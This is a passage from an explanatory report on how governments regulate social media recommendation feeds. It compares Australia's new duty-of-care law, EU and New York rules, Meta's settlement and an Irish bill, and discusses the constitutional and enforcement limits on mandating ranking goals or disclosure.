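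The US government and the Australian opposition have objected to the Act as a whole. The American ambassador, David Brat, said that vaguely defined harms and large fines "will push platforms to censor lawful speech". Angus Taylor, the opposition leader, has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election. These objections are mostly about the duty to protect people from harmful content, and apply much less to a choice of feed. The maximum penalty for breaching the duty is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For Meta, the maximum would be about $10 billion based on its 2025 revenue, though a court would set the actual amount.

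The number of people who leave the recommended feed will probably depend on how the notice is worded. Few users look for ranking controls, but far more may respond to a prompt in the app. If even a quarter of Australians switched, politicians and publishers there would be noticeably affected. None of the feed experiments was large enough to have that effect. Researchers could then check whether Australians had begun to write differently from people in comparable countries.

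### Rules in Europe and the United States

The European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not use profiling, the use of personal data to predict what someone will like. Platforms don't have to make this version the default or show posts in chronological order. A platform can instead list the most popular videos in a country, which requires no information about the viewer but still rewards whatever gets the most engagement.

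American states have concentrated on children. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, requires platforms to get a parent's consent before giving anyone under 18 an "addictive feed", broadly one that selects posts using data about the user. Meta's settlement lets teenagers switch to a chronological feed without personalisation and lets parents make it the default. Meta signed the settlement on 25 August, and the court has since entered the judgment, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

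A bill from People Before Profit, a left-wing Irish party, goes further. The *Online Safety (Recommender Algorithms) Bill 2025 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes a ban on recommendation algorithms for minors on video-sharing platforms. Adults would get recommendations based on profiling only if they opted in.

| | Users covered | What the measure provides | If the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
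| Australia | Over 16 | A choice between recommendations and followed accounts | Depends on rules still to come |
| European Union | All users of the largest platforms | An option without profiling | Profiling continues |
| New York | Under 18 | No addictive feed without a parent's consent | No addictive feed |
| Meta settlement | Under 18 | An optional chronological feed | Recommendations continue unless a parent changes the default |
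| Irish bill | Adults on video-sharing platforms | Profiling only for those who opt in | No profiling |

The last column may matter most because a default affects far more users than an optional setting does, as with Meta's hidden like counts. Among the users it covers, New York's law is therefore likely to change far more feeds than the European law.

### Why laws rarely set a new objective

These measures let people avoid a ranking or keep it away from children, but none requires platforms to reward understanding between opponents or any other specific outcome.

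In the United States, a law ordering platforms to bridge political divides would probably raise First Amendment problems. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Texas and Florida laws on content moderation, the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to show in its feed as protected speech, much like a newspaper's choice of articles. The Court also said that a government may not interfere with private speech to impose its own idea of ideological balance. A bridging law would come close to doing that.

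The court left open how to treat feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards of their own. A pure engagement ranking might therefore have less protection than a bridging one. If so, a state could more easily restrict engagement ranking than require bridging.

Even where the constitution allows more, a regulator must be able to tell whether a platform has complied. Anyone can check whether a platform honors a user's choice of feed. GeekRadar suggests choosing the followed-accounts feed on Friday and checking on Saturday whether that choice is still in effect. A duty to reduce affective polarization would be far harder to enforce, because the effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge was barely detectable and an election could easily mask a change of that size. If the law instead set a target for diverse approval, a platform could meet it by promoting uncontroversial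 content such as cat videos.

Many people also don't trust governments with this power. Australia's government dropped a proposed ministerial power to define new harms after critics said it could amount to political censorship, according to The Queenslander's *Social media bill revamp snatches minister’s powers* (2026). A power to define good posts would be more sensitive, because ministers could call their critics unconstructive. Even an honest definition might favour whoever is in office, since an opposition party's job is largely to attack the government.

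Britain has considered going further by requiring social media companies to prioritise trusted news, as part of an overhaul of public service media (Virgin Radio Dubai, *UK considers forcing social media firms to prioritise trusted news*). The companies say such rules could override users' choices and disadvantage other creators. The benefit is also uncertain, because adding posts from reliable outlets did not improve news knowledge in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

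### Requiring platforms to measure and disclose

A law can require a company to measure the effects of its ranking without telling it what to aim for. Australia's September draft, the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (Australian Department of Infrastructure, 2026), required a written risk assessment at least once a year and before any change that could add new risks. Companies had to identify the design features behind each risk and record how well they expected their countermeasures to work and why. The regulator could set the metrics and obtain the assessment within 30 days of asking. The law as passed keeps the annual assessments, according to *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026).

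A rule like this might have made a difference at Facebook in 2018. The company would have had to write down the foreseeable risks of its new ranking weights before launching them, and a regulator could have asked to see its reasoning.

Australia's assessments may barely cover political hostility, however. The bill frames safety as protection from harmful content and conduct, so UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, sees little sign that the assessments would cover risks to democracy or electoral integrity in practice. Those risks are central to the EU's Digital Services Act, which also requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year.

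Outside researchers could do some of the checking. According to Mallesons, the draft allowed the regulator to give them access to platforms' data and let them study the platforms through accounts with false identities.

A stronger rule would make large platforms run long experiments and publish the results. A regulator could require a platform to keep some users on an alternative ranking for a year, then report the thermometer gap, user satisfaction and time spent for both groups. Running such an experiment would cost the platform far less than it costs outside researchers.

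Companies could object that the details would help manipulators and competitors. In the United States, they could also sue. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech, because the court found that this probably compelled them to speak on contested subjects. A requirement to report the results of an experiment may be easier to defend, since companies wouldn't have to define any of these categories.

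Disclosure could also discourage companies from doing research at all, since the findings can be used against them in court. EPIC notes that the states' case against Meta relied heavily on the company's own internal research. A regulator could reduce this problem by prescribing the measurements, so that companies couldn't avoid bad results by not looking for them. But if the rule only required disclosure, a company could publish a bad result and leave its ranking unchanged.
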